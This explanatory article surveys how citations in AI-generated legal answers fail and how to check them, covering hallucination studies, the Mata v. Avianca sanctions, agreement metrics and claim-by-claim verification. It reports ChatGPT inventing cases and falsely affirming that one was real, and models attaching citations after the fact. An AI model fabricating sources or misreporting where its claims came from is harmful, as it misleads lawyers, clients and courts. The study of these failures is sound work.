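# Verifying cited sources in AI-generated legal research answers

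## How generated legal answers cite sources, and why the citations need checking

Legal research tools built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer legal questions in ordinary prose. An answer may run to several paragraphs and cite court decisions, statutes and regulations. It is made up of claims, which are single checkable statements such as a rule of law or a description of what a court decided. To verify the answer, a reader checks for each claim whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

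A lawyer usually needs more than the rule from a generated legal answer. Suppose a client injured a knee on an international flight and the airline then went bankrupt. The lawyer needs to know whether the bankruptcy pauses the client's deadline to sue, but also which court decided that question, whether other courts must follow the decision, what exceptions it left open, and whether a later decision has overturned it.

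Citations serve a different purpose in law than in an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia's footnote to the boiling point of ethanol records where the writer found the figure, which would be true without the footnote. In US law, past decisions are themselves part of the law, so the cited case is the reason a judge should accept the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) therefore treats a misdescribed case as no better than an invented one, because in both a party is trying to win with made-up law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) likewise treats a citation as a separate assertion by the writer that the source supports the claim.

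### The parts of a case citation

Verma takes this citation apart as an example:

*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

The names are those of the parties. Court opinions appear in numbered series of volumes, which lawyers call reporters. F.R.D. is one of these, *Federal Rules Decisions*, and 217 is the volume. The opinion begins on page 309. Page 322 is the pinpoint, the exact page the writer relies on. The parentheses give the court, here the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, and the year of the decision. A citation to a statute is simpler and usually gives the title of the code and the section, as in 42 U.S.C. § 1983.

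The pinpoint matters because an opinion contains more than the court's decision. It also includes the facts, both sides' arguments, and summaries of other cases, and it may come with a dissent. Lawyers usually cite a case for its holding, which is the legal determination the court makes in deciding the case. Under the system of precedent, courts look to earlier holdings, some of which are binding, meaning a court must follow them, while others are only persuasive. A court overrules an earlier holding when it has the power to reject it and does so. The US Supreme Court did this in 2022, when *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*.

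A citation doesn't show whether a case is still good law, meaning that no later authority has overruled, reversed or superseded it on the point at issue. The citation to *Casey*, for example, looks the same now as it did before *Dobbs* overruled the case. Lawyers check this in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision.

Some citations are not meant as direct support for a legal rule. A lawyer may cite an earlier ruling only to record what happened in the same lawsuit, or may put a signal before a case, such as *cf.* for an analogy or *but see* for opposing authority. In the two collections of court opinions and briefs that Verma studied, 69–70% of the citations were used as direct support for a legal rule. An error in one of these removes the support for the argument.

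### How a research tool arrives at its citations

A language model working alone composes an answer from patterns it learned in training. That may be enough for a famous case, but the training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure one, and the model can still produce a plausible name, year or page number. Most legal research products try to avoid this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first searches a database and a language model then writes from the results. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this design to an open-book exam.

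The system turns the user's question into a search, either by keywords or by converting the text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that lies close to the embeddings of passages with similar meaning. The search selects a handful of documents from a collection that may hold millions. Many systems then filter these and extract the passages that look most useful. The system adds the passages and the question to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to the documents.

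Each stage can produce a bad citation, and Magesh and colleagues traced many examples. In the spring of 2024, they put 202 legal questions to three commercial products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false or wrongly sourced statements in 17% to 33% of answers. The products have changed since then, so the examples are more useful for understanding how the design fails than for judging the current versions.

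Sometimes the search finds the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. When asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss in a case about a plane crash, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence. A lawyer would have identified the issue before searching. A passage can also match the wording of the question but not be valid authority, because it comes from the wrong state or was written before the rule changed. In one answer, Lexis+ AI linked to a real abortion case that no court had overturned, but took from it a description of *Casey*, which *Dobbs* had already overruled.

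The model can also misstate a relevant case that the search found. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, did this with two real cases. It cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. It cited *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online game *Second Life*, as a case in which the court recognized players' intellectual property in what they made, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

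A third source of error is the model's memory. According to Magesh and colleagues, a model's training text may cover a general rule far more than its exception, so the model may repeat the rule even when the retrieved document sets out the exception. If the system adds citations after writing, it will look for a document that resembles the sentence, even though the sentence didn't come from that document. The researchers suspected that Westlaw's product added citations this way and left out cases that Westlaw's own citator had marked with a red flag. They could not look inside the product, but inferred this from its behavior, having seen it state propositions from overruled cases without citing anything. Readers then have no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

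The products tended to fail at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the faulty answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. A faulty answer can have more than one cause. Better search would therefore have prevented many of the errors from Lexis+ AI but relatively few of those from Westlaw's tool.

### Invented cases, and real cases that do not support the claim

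Invented citations became notorious through the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata alleged that a serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries in international air travel. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work for Mata, used ChatGPT to look for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He believed ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. When he typed requests such as "show me more cases", Castel (2023) wrote, the chatbot "complied by making them up".

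One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which had a volume number, a page number and the names of three real judges. The page number belongs to a different case. Schwartz searched for the full opinion and could not find it, but did not disclose this. When he later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing without reading any of the cited decisions.

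Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan found that both lawyers acted in bad faith, in part because they stood by the fake cases after the court questioned them. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law". According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whom the fake opinions named as author.

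Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases cited in the same filing, and that the few they did locate did not support the points Mata's side had cited them for. The fake *Varghese* opinion also cited real decisions as if they dealt with bankruptcy's automatic halt on lawsuits. One of these, *In re Rimstat*, concerns sanctions against lawyers for misconduct and does not discuss that halt.

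Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by November 2026. More than 800 of them involve licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert wrote. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

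Liu and colleagues had found a less steady trend in older models when they gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of citations that were invented or paired one case's name with another's page fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Charlotin's numbers fell after that, so the two findings need not conflict. However, a case enters his database only when somebody has noticed the error and a court has written about it, and a misused case is much harder to notice than a missing one.

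Software can also easily detect citations to cases that don't exist. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit, runs a free lookup tool that checks citations against more than 18 million on its CourtListener site and flags those it cannot find. Hicks, writing for the project, says the tool shows that a case exists and where to read it, but that determining whether the case supports the point "still takes a careful read".

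Two court filings cite real cases for material the opinions don't contain, so checking that the cases exist would not reveal the errors. The filing Verma describes cites *Zubulake*, discussed above, with the correct name, volume and page, and attributes to it a quotation about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise. The quotation fits the general subject of the *Zubulake* litigation but appears nowhere in the opinion. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must identify the precise defamatory words, which the decision does not address.

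To catch errors like these, a reader has to open the case, find the passage, understand it in context, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Verma notes that two passages can discuss the same doctrine in the same vocabulary and still support different propositions, so a quick look tends to be falsely reassuring. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document, which adds to the reading, and draw them from less familiar cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while for one GPT-4o release the figure was 105. A lawyer may recognize from memory that a landmark case has been misused, but is unlikely to do so with a case that few people have read.

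### Measuring how well a checker works

Research on citation checking relies on a few standard measures, illustrated here with an invented example. A brief contains 100 citations, 20 bad and 80 good. A checker, which may be a person or a program, flags 24 of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good citations | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

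Recall is the share of bad citations that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good citations that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall means little by itself, because a checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall but a 100% false positive rate.

Precision also depends on the share of citations that are bad. If the same checker reviews a more careful brief, with 10 bad citations and 90 good ones, it flags 8 bad citations and 9 good ones at the same recall and false positive rate. Its precision falls to 47%, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

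All three measures assume that somebody knows which citations are really bad. In practice that knowledge comes from human reviewers, who do not always agree, and researchers often report their agreement as kappa. Say two lawyers each read the 100 citations. Both call the same 15 bad and the same 75 good, and they split on the remaining 10, with each lawyer alone in calling 5 of them bad. They agree on 90%. But each called 20% bad and 80% good, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

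kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Magesh and colleagues reported 85.4% agreement between their reviewers and a kappa of 0.77. Their kappa is higher than the one in the invented example, even though their raw agreement is lower. They used three labels instead of two, and chance agreement in their sample works out to only about 37%.

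When nearly all the citations are good, kappa can fall below zero even if reviewers agree on most of them. If two lawyers each call 5 of the 100 citations bad, and never the same ones, they agree on 90%, but chance would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Verma found this problem when three legal analysts labeled the same ten citations from briefs. They were unanimous on eight, yet a version of kappa for several raters came to −0.07. Verma relied instead on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to such imbalance, which gave 0.85 for the same labels.

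## What it means for a source to support a legal claim

Reviewers need a shared idea of what makes a citation bad before anyone can measure how often they agree. Six properties matter, and a citation can have some but not others.

Existence means the cited case, statute or page is real and the citation leads to it. A quotation is accurate if the quoted words appear in the source. Fidelity means the answer describes the source accurately, including its conditions and exceptions. Support means the source backs the particular claim it is cited for. The good-law requirement, introduced above for cases, also applies to statutes, so a repealed statute fails it. A claim is correct if it states the law accurately, whatever source it cites.

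*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) grades citations in Chinese-language legal research reports for existence, fidelity and support, which it calls applicability, and describes a failure of each. One report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the researchers could not find in any legal source. Another cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property but failed on fidelity, because it said the court had treated a transfer of land-use rights as a gift contract. One of the parties had argued this, and the court rejected it. A third citation, to Article 186 of China's Contract Law, failed only on support. The report cited it to argue that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not cover real estate given away in a divorce agreement, but the article let donors revoke a gift before the transfer, with a few exceptions, none of which concerned divorce.

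For any two of the six properties, at least one example below has one but not the other. A dash means the example doesn't determine whether the property holds.

| Citation | Exists | Quotation accurate | Fidelity | Support | Good law | Claim correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented case, cited for a true rule | no | – | – | no | – | yes |
| A real case, with "carve-outs" misquoted as "exclusions" | yes | no | yes | yes | – | – |
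| *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its holding | yes | – | no | no | yes | no |
| Article 186, described accurately but cited for a divorce exception | yes | – | yes | no | – | – |
| *Miranda v. Arizona*, cited for the right to same-sex marriage | yes | – | – | no | yes | yes |
| *Casey*, quoted accurately as the current test for abortion laws | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

An accurate quotation can also mislead. For example, the words about players' intellectual property in *Bragg*, the *Second Life* case, are not the court's own view, so a brief that quoted them as the court's view would be misleading.

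Reviewers have to check whether a case is still good law on the specific point it is cited for. A red flag in Westlaw's citator means that a case is no longer good law for at least one of its points, but the others may still stand. Li and colleagues consider whether a statute is still in force when they score existence, and they give an expired statute half credit. For court decisions, they record only whether the case can be found, so an overruled case loses no credit at that step.

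### Which answers count as hallucinations

Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers instead of single citations, using two of these ideas, correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is relevant and contains nothing false, even if it covers only part of the question. They then checked whether each correct answer was grounded, meaning that its key statements cite valid and relevant legal sources. They illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

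| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | correct | grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | correct | misgrounded | hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | correct | ungrounded | incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | incorrect | not assessed | hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | refusal | not assessed | incomplete |

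An answer therefore counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A correct answer without citations does not count as one because it makes no false statement about a source, although it is of little use to a lawyer.

"Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it sticks to the documents the system received. If a user asks about Ohio law and the system retrieves a Texas case and summarizes it accurately, a computer scientist could call the answer grounded. Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded because the Texas case does not govern the question.

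Magesh and colleagues chose a broad definition of hallucination partly because vendors had used much narrower ones. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. They point out that, by that standard, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion.

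Because the researchers did not assess groundedness for incorrect answers, their typology puts a false answer that accurately reports an outdated case under the same label as one that misreads a current case. This matters for citation checking because the two errors need different fixes. The first requires a better check on whether the law has changed, while the second requires reading the case more accurately.

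### Five kinds of error from court filings

Liu and colleagues started from mistakes that courts and opposing parties had found in real filings, and sorted them into five types:

- Non-existent citation. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and there is no such case.
- Mismatched case name. A lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, but the database number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York.
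- Wrong pinpoint page. The case is right, but the quoted or described material is not on the cited page. The filing that Liu and colleagues use as an example had no pinpoint at all, and the court warned that it would disregard such citations.
- Misquotation. A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court decision, for a phrase about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct. The phrase does not appear in the decision.
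- Misrepresented content. The case is real but does not support the proposition, as with *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the Pennsylvania defamation case.

A single citation can contain several of these errors, such as a mismatched name and a false quotation. To test checkers, however, Liu and colleagues put only one error into each citation. Their artificial misquotations replace one or two words with synonyms, which makes the quotation inaccurate but preserves its meaning. In real filings, errors often occur together. The invented *Zubulake* quotation about a "nondelegable" duty got the words wrong and also attributed to the opinion a statement of law that it does not contain.

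Non-existent and mismatched citations are both failures of existence, since neither leads to the named case. Misrepresented content covers failures of both fidelity and support. In one test item, a holding that "these rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge became a statement about any private policies under Kansas law. That statement misdescribes the case and is broader than the case can support, so separating the two failures would add little.

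None of the five types covers overruled cases, so a reviewer who used the list as a complete checklist would pass an accurate quotation from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

### A general test, and what law adds to it

Researchers outside law have tried to define support for any kind of text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system must supply source passages, P, along with a statement, s. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer, interpreting s as of a particular time, would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

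Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as February 25, 1943, and the album's release as November 1968 passes the test, though it never mentions his age. The statement also has to make sense alone, so a reviewer given "He was 25 years old" first fills in who "he" was and when he was that age.

The test works well for plain misdescriptions. For example, nobody who had read *Robers* would affirm the statement "According to *Robers*, a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money". The test alone is not enough for other legal claims.

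It is difficult to decide who the hearer should be. Rashkin and colleagues imagine two generic speakers with no prior information about each other. But judges write for lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues note that legal documents rely on an immense amount of background knowledge. A general reader might not notice that a paragraph summarizes one side's argument. The hearer should therefore be a lawyer who knows the jurisdiction, and the sentence to affirm should identify who made the claim. Somebody who has seen the passage could find "According to *Bragg*, players have full intellectual property protection" plausible, but not "The court in *Bragg* held that players have full intellectual property protection."

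The other difficulty is that a legal citation usually implies that the source still counts as law, which the AIS definition does not cover. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source, and the truth of the statement, to other measures. This is sensible for an encyclopedia, where a reader can check separately whether a source is reliable. The definition does include a time, but only to fix the meaning of phrases such as "over 15 years ago". A statement can therefore meet the definition even if the cited source was no longer law at that time.

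### Hard cases

Courts often write more than they need to decide a case. Lawyers call these remarks dicta, and later courts may find them persuasive but need not follow them. Such a remark fully supports the claim that the court made it, gives weaker support to the claim that it states the law correctly, and gives no support to the claim that it was the court's holding. Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand partly because they thought language models could not tell a holding from dicta and would accept a claim that rested only on dicta.

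The background section of an opinion can mislead in a similar way. An answer from Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorized sleeping on state land a misdemeanor. The opinion describes that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down in the same decision.

A dissent appears in the same document as the court's decision, but it gives the views of judges who were outvoted. Verma created test items by changing the page numbers in real citations. One item cites *United States v. Seckinger* for the rule that courts read unclear contract language against the party that drafted it. Verma moved the pinpoint from pages 884–885, which support the claim, to pages 890–891, which belong to a dissent and do not state the rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and said that the passage reflected the rule. Even if the dissent had stated the rule,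 those pages would only have shown what the dissenting judges thought.

Omitted exceptions are harder to grade, because every summary omits something. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit a dying person's statement about the cause of death in a homicide prosecution or a civil case. Ask Practical Law AI described the rule as commonly used in homicide prosecutions but in theory applicable to any case that met the conditions. This answer would not mislead a lawyer in a civil suit, but it would wrongly suggest to a lawyer in a robbery prosecution that the rule could apply.

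The same tool made the reverse mistake with a law that allows some suits against the US government over the conduct of federal officers. It wrote that the law applies only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests, but according to the article it cited, the law has no such limit. Li and colleagues give full credit for a "minor omission" and half credit for a "key omission", but whether an omission is minor or key can depend on the client's facts.

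In support by analogy, the source does not address the claim directly. For example, a lawyer might argue that a gym must warn its members about a wet floor, and cite a decision that a supermarket had to warn its shoppers. The decision does not entail anything about gyms, but it may still be the best authority available, and Verma notes that legal arguments often proceed this way. The citation is acceptable if the lawyer writes that "the reasoning about supermarkets applies equally to gyms", which is openly an argument that the judge can accept or reject, but not if the lawyer writes that "courts require gyms to warn members", which misstates the case. Putting the signal *cf.* before the citation has a similar effect to making the argument openly. Verma's main tests leave out citations used for background, comparison or contrast, which made up 20% of the citations in the court opinions and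 27% in the briefs, so the results concern direct support only.

Courts can also refuse an analogy. When a court distinguishes an earlier case, it explains that the case does not apply because the facts or the stage of the lawsuit differ. The earlier case remains good law, and a citation to it can still be on point.

Some claims need more than one source. Rashkin and colleagues allow for this by letting the source consist of several passages. Three passages that each give the running time of one *Lord of the Rings* film support a claim about the total, if the reader knows that the three films make up the trilogy. In a legal example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the deadline for certain whistleblower retaliation suits. The Supreme Court had found the statute ambiguous, and Congress then amended it, so an answer that reports both events needs both the decision and the amended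 statute. A reviewer who tested each source against the whole sentence would reject both, even though together they fully support it. The reviewer should either split the sentence or read the sources together. If reading them together requires a further legal step, such as deciding that a term means the same thing in both, that step may need its own authority.

An ordinary citation cannot establish that no legal authority exists on a question. Lexis+ AI wrote that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not definitively ruled on what employees must prove to show retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* for one standard and two trial court decisions for another. But *Lapham* was the controlling decision and the others were older rulings by lower courts, so the answer's own citation disproved its claim. Usually no cited source would settle the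 matter, and the reviewer would have to repeat the search. A court's statement that the question was still undecided would help, but only up to the date of that statement. A negative claim about a single document is much easier to check. When Westlaw's tool wrote that one Supreme Court opinion never mentioned an earlier case, a reader could find the mention in the text.

*Casey* is the hardest of these examples because a reviewer can read the cited source carefully and still miss the mistake. The Lexis+ AI answer mentioned earlier gave the undue burden test as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which LexisNexis's own citator marked with a positive symbol. A reviewer could confirm that the case existed, that the passage matched the answer and that the case was still good law. But the answer was wrong, because *Dobbs* had replaced the test with the more lenient rational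 basis review. To catch the error, the reviewer also has to check the status of the authority that the passage relies on, in this case *Casey*.

Ask Practical Law AI made the same false claim with worse citations. All three articles it cited discuss the overruling, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so reading them would have been enough to show that the claim was false.

Whether *Casey* supports the claim depends partly on how support is defined. It does under the AIS test, because a reader would agree that, according to *Casey*, the undue burden test applies. Magesh and colleagues treat citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, though they concede that such a case can still help a lawyer start researching. It is clearer to record separately that the text supports the claim and that the case is no longer good law. A historian of abortion law could then cite *Casey*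 for a claim about 1992 without a reviewer having to mark the citation as unsupported.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a claim even though the model did not use it to write the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. (This differs from fidelity, which concerns how accurately an answer describes its source.) Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a matching document, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The text is the same either way. Post-rationalization can also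 produce a bad citation, such as one to a document about Berlin's nightlife that happens to contain the word "Berlin".

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then added four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead, even though the article was still among the passages.

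The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers did no better. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points but not a much smaller one.

Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported rates of up to 57% in a larger model, but they did not compare their results with runs with nothing planted. Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison and found that it can matter a great deal. In one version of the test, their model cited a passage every time before it was altered and 79–90% of the time afterward. None of these experiments used legal questions. A model may be less able to answer obscure legal questions from memory, so the rates could be quite different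 for them.

This distinction hardly matters to the lawyer who signs a court filing. The judge will compare the claim with the cited case, and how the writer found the case does not affect whether it supports the claim. Lawyers often know a rule before they look for a case to cite.

Faithfulness matters more when a lawyer decides how far to trust the rest of an answer. A lawyer who checks five citations and finds them sound may assume that the model wrote the whole answer from current documents. If it wrote from memory and attached the citations later, the unchecked sentences may reflect the law as it stood when the model was trained. Wallat and colleagues also argue that faithfulness matters in legal search because the documents are complex and simple checks of support may miss errors, which is a good reason for developers to measure it. But a faithful citation can still point to an overruled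 case, so measuring faithfulness cannot replace checking the law.

### When lawyers disagree about what a case means

Lawyers argue about what cases stand for, so it may seem odd to expect a right answer on whether a case supports a claim. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars regard law as an "essentially contested" concept, and that there may be no documents that settle a new question.

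Some claims leave more room for disagreement than others, however. In *United States v. Haymond*, the Supreme Court held one application of a federal sentencing provision unconstitutional, but it split 4–1–4, so no opinion had majority support. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far that decision reaches. In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, a defendant later relied on *Haymond* to challenge the same statute, but a federal appeals court distinguished *Haymond* and rejected the argument. Westlaw's tool wrote that the appeals court had recognized the statute as unconstitutional, which is false under any reading of *Haymond*.

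Data from Li and colleagues fit this pattern. Two legal experts independently labeled the same citations to statutes and other rules. They agreed on whether the source existed for all 257 citations they checked, but agreed on fidelity for only 80% of 137 citations and on support for 88% of 204. Li and colleagues present these labels as the result of applying their instructions, not as proof of objective legal truth.

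When lawyers disagree about how to read a case, a reviewer can often check a claim about it without deciding who is right, by looking at how strongly the claim is worded. "*Haymond* can be read to cover other parts of the statute" may be supported even if most lawyers would reject that reading. "*Haymond* held that the whole statute is invalid" is unsupported because it states a contested reading as settled law.

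Labels for whether a source supports a claim can be yes-or-no or graded. Verma used yes or no, while acknowledging that lawyers also weigh whether a case is binding, how similar its facts are and how later courts have treated it. The main argument for yes or no is that somebody has to decide whether the citation can stay in the brief. A label of "partially supports" leaves that decision unmade, and half credit can make a serious error look minor. The dying-declaration answer was mostly accurate, but a lawyer who relied on it in a robbery trial would be wrong. Calculating recall and the false positive rate also requires a cutoff between good and bad citations, so researchers who start with a graded scale eventually have to choose one.

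Reviewers may also be unable to apply fine distinctions reliably. Li and colleagues use separate labels for "partially supports" and "overextended inference", but both earn half credit. The two experts' agreement on support was 88% when measured by label and 96% when measured by score, so most of their disagreements were between labels with the same score.

There is also a good argument for graded labels, because "no" covers mistakes of very different sizes. A pinpoint that is three pages off takes a minute to correct, but a case that held the opposite may leave the argument with no authority. A writer who sees only "no" also can't tell whether to change the page, narrow the claim or find another case. Magesh and colleagues used fixed categories but say that groundedness may exist on a spectrum.

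A reviewer can keep most of what is useful in a scale by answering yes or no to whether the source supports the claim exactly as written, then separately noting what would correct the claim. The dying-declaration claim would get a no, with a note that the rule would support it if the writer changed "any case" to "a homicide prosecution or a civil case".

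## How a long answer is checked claim by claim

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so most methods check each claim separately. They split the answer into claims, restore any context lost in the split, pair each claim with its citations, obtain the cited passage, decide whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. A lawyer can do all of this by hand, but researchers usually have language models do most of it.

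This invented answer, about the law of an invented state, illustrates the steps:

> A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days after the lease ends (Deposit Act, Section 12). A landlord who misses the deadline owes the tenant double the deposit (Section 14). The deadline applies to houses and apartments (*Avery*; *Booth*). A tenant can waive the deadline only in writing (Section 16). A tenant can sue for the deposit in small claims court (*Cole*).

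The first citation is sound. But Section 14 doubles the deposit only for landlords who acted in bad faith. *Avery* dealt only with houses, while *Booth* covered houses and apartments. The legislature has repealed Section 16, and *Cole* does not exist.

### Splitting the answer and restoring context

The sentence is the simplest unit to check, but the third sentence above makes two claims, one about houses and one about apartments. A language model can separate them if told how finely to split the text and how much of it to keep. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of research systems on Canadian case law, uses a prompt with settings for both. One example in the prompt is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." With both settings on low, the only claim left is that Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher. This removes two errors before anyone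 checks them, since Babbage was English and was not a food critic.

Some systems skip whole parts of an answer when they check its claims. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, prompts its model to skip conclusions, rhetorical sentences and restatements of the question. In *GANDR* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues had a model write legal answers in five parts and then audit them in a separate session, where it could not see its earlier reasoning. The audit split only the explanation of the rule and its application to the facts into claims. Neither system checks the stated conclusion as a separate claim, although it is the part the client is most likely to act on. Qian and colleagues also compared the audit's verdicts on 148 claims with those of two law-trained reviewers. The comparison included only claims the audit had already extracted, so it could not reveal any the audit had missed.

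Errors in splitting an answer into claims may usually be small. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, reports a hand check of 120 passages and the claims extracted from them. Eleven had problems, such as a slight change of meaning or a pronoun that referred to nothing, and none had lost a claim entirely. Correcting the problems changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average. Legal sentences often contain more conditions, so the figures could be worse for law.

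Splitting claims more finely can make checking less accurate. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of citations to pages in scanned documents, compared checking each claim whole with splitting it into smaller facts that all had to pass. Splitting lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model, because errors on the separate facts added up. Checking claims whole also did better on 2,687 pairs of legal claims and citations, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier work in which splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones. The *AtomCite* results, which came from leading models, fit that pattern. The 2025 paper also cites a finding that trivial claims can inflate a score, since they nearly always pass.

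Splitting can also make a bad claim pass the check. The landlord answer's second sentence splits into two smaller claims, that a landlord who misses the deadline can owe a penalty and that the penalty is double the deposit. Section 14 supports each of these but not the whole sentence, because the sentence omits the bad faith condition. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking in general, proposes rescoring the evidence for each piece against the full claim. This would help here because the condition is in Section 14 itself, but it doesn't solve the harder case in which the condition is elsewhere, such as in another section of the statute.

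The fourth sentence, "A tenant can waive it only in writing", can't be checked without its context. The checker has to replace "it" with the 30-day deadline and name the state, or it may compare the claim with another state's law. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a man discussed government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim omits the podcast, a checker might find his views on regulating AI or health care and wrongly call the claim false. It is hard to tell beforehand which details matter, so the paper recommends measuring how a claim's wording affects the verdict.

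Restoring a sentence's context before splitting it can also help, because the surrounding text is still available. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model follow this order. The model may also report that it cannot restore the context, which is safer than guessing.

### Pairing claims with citations

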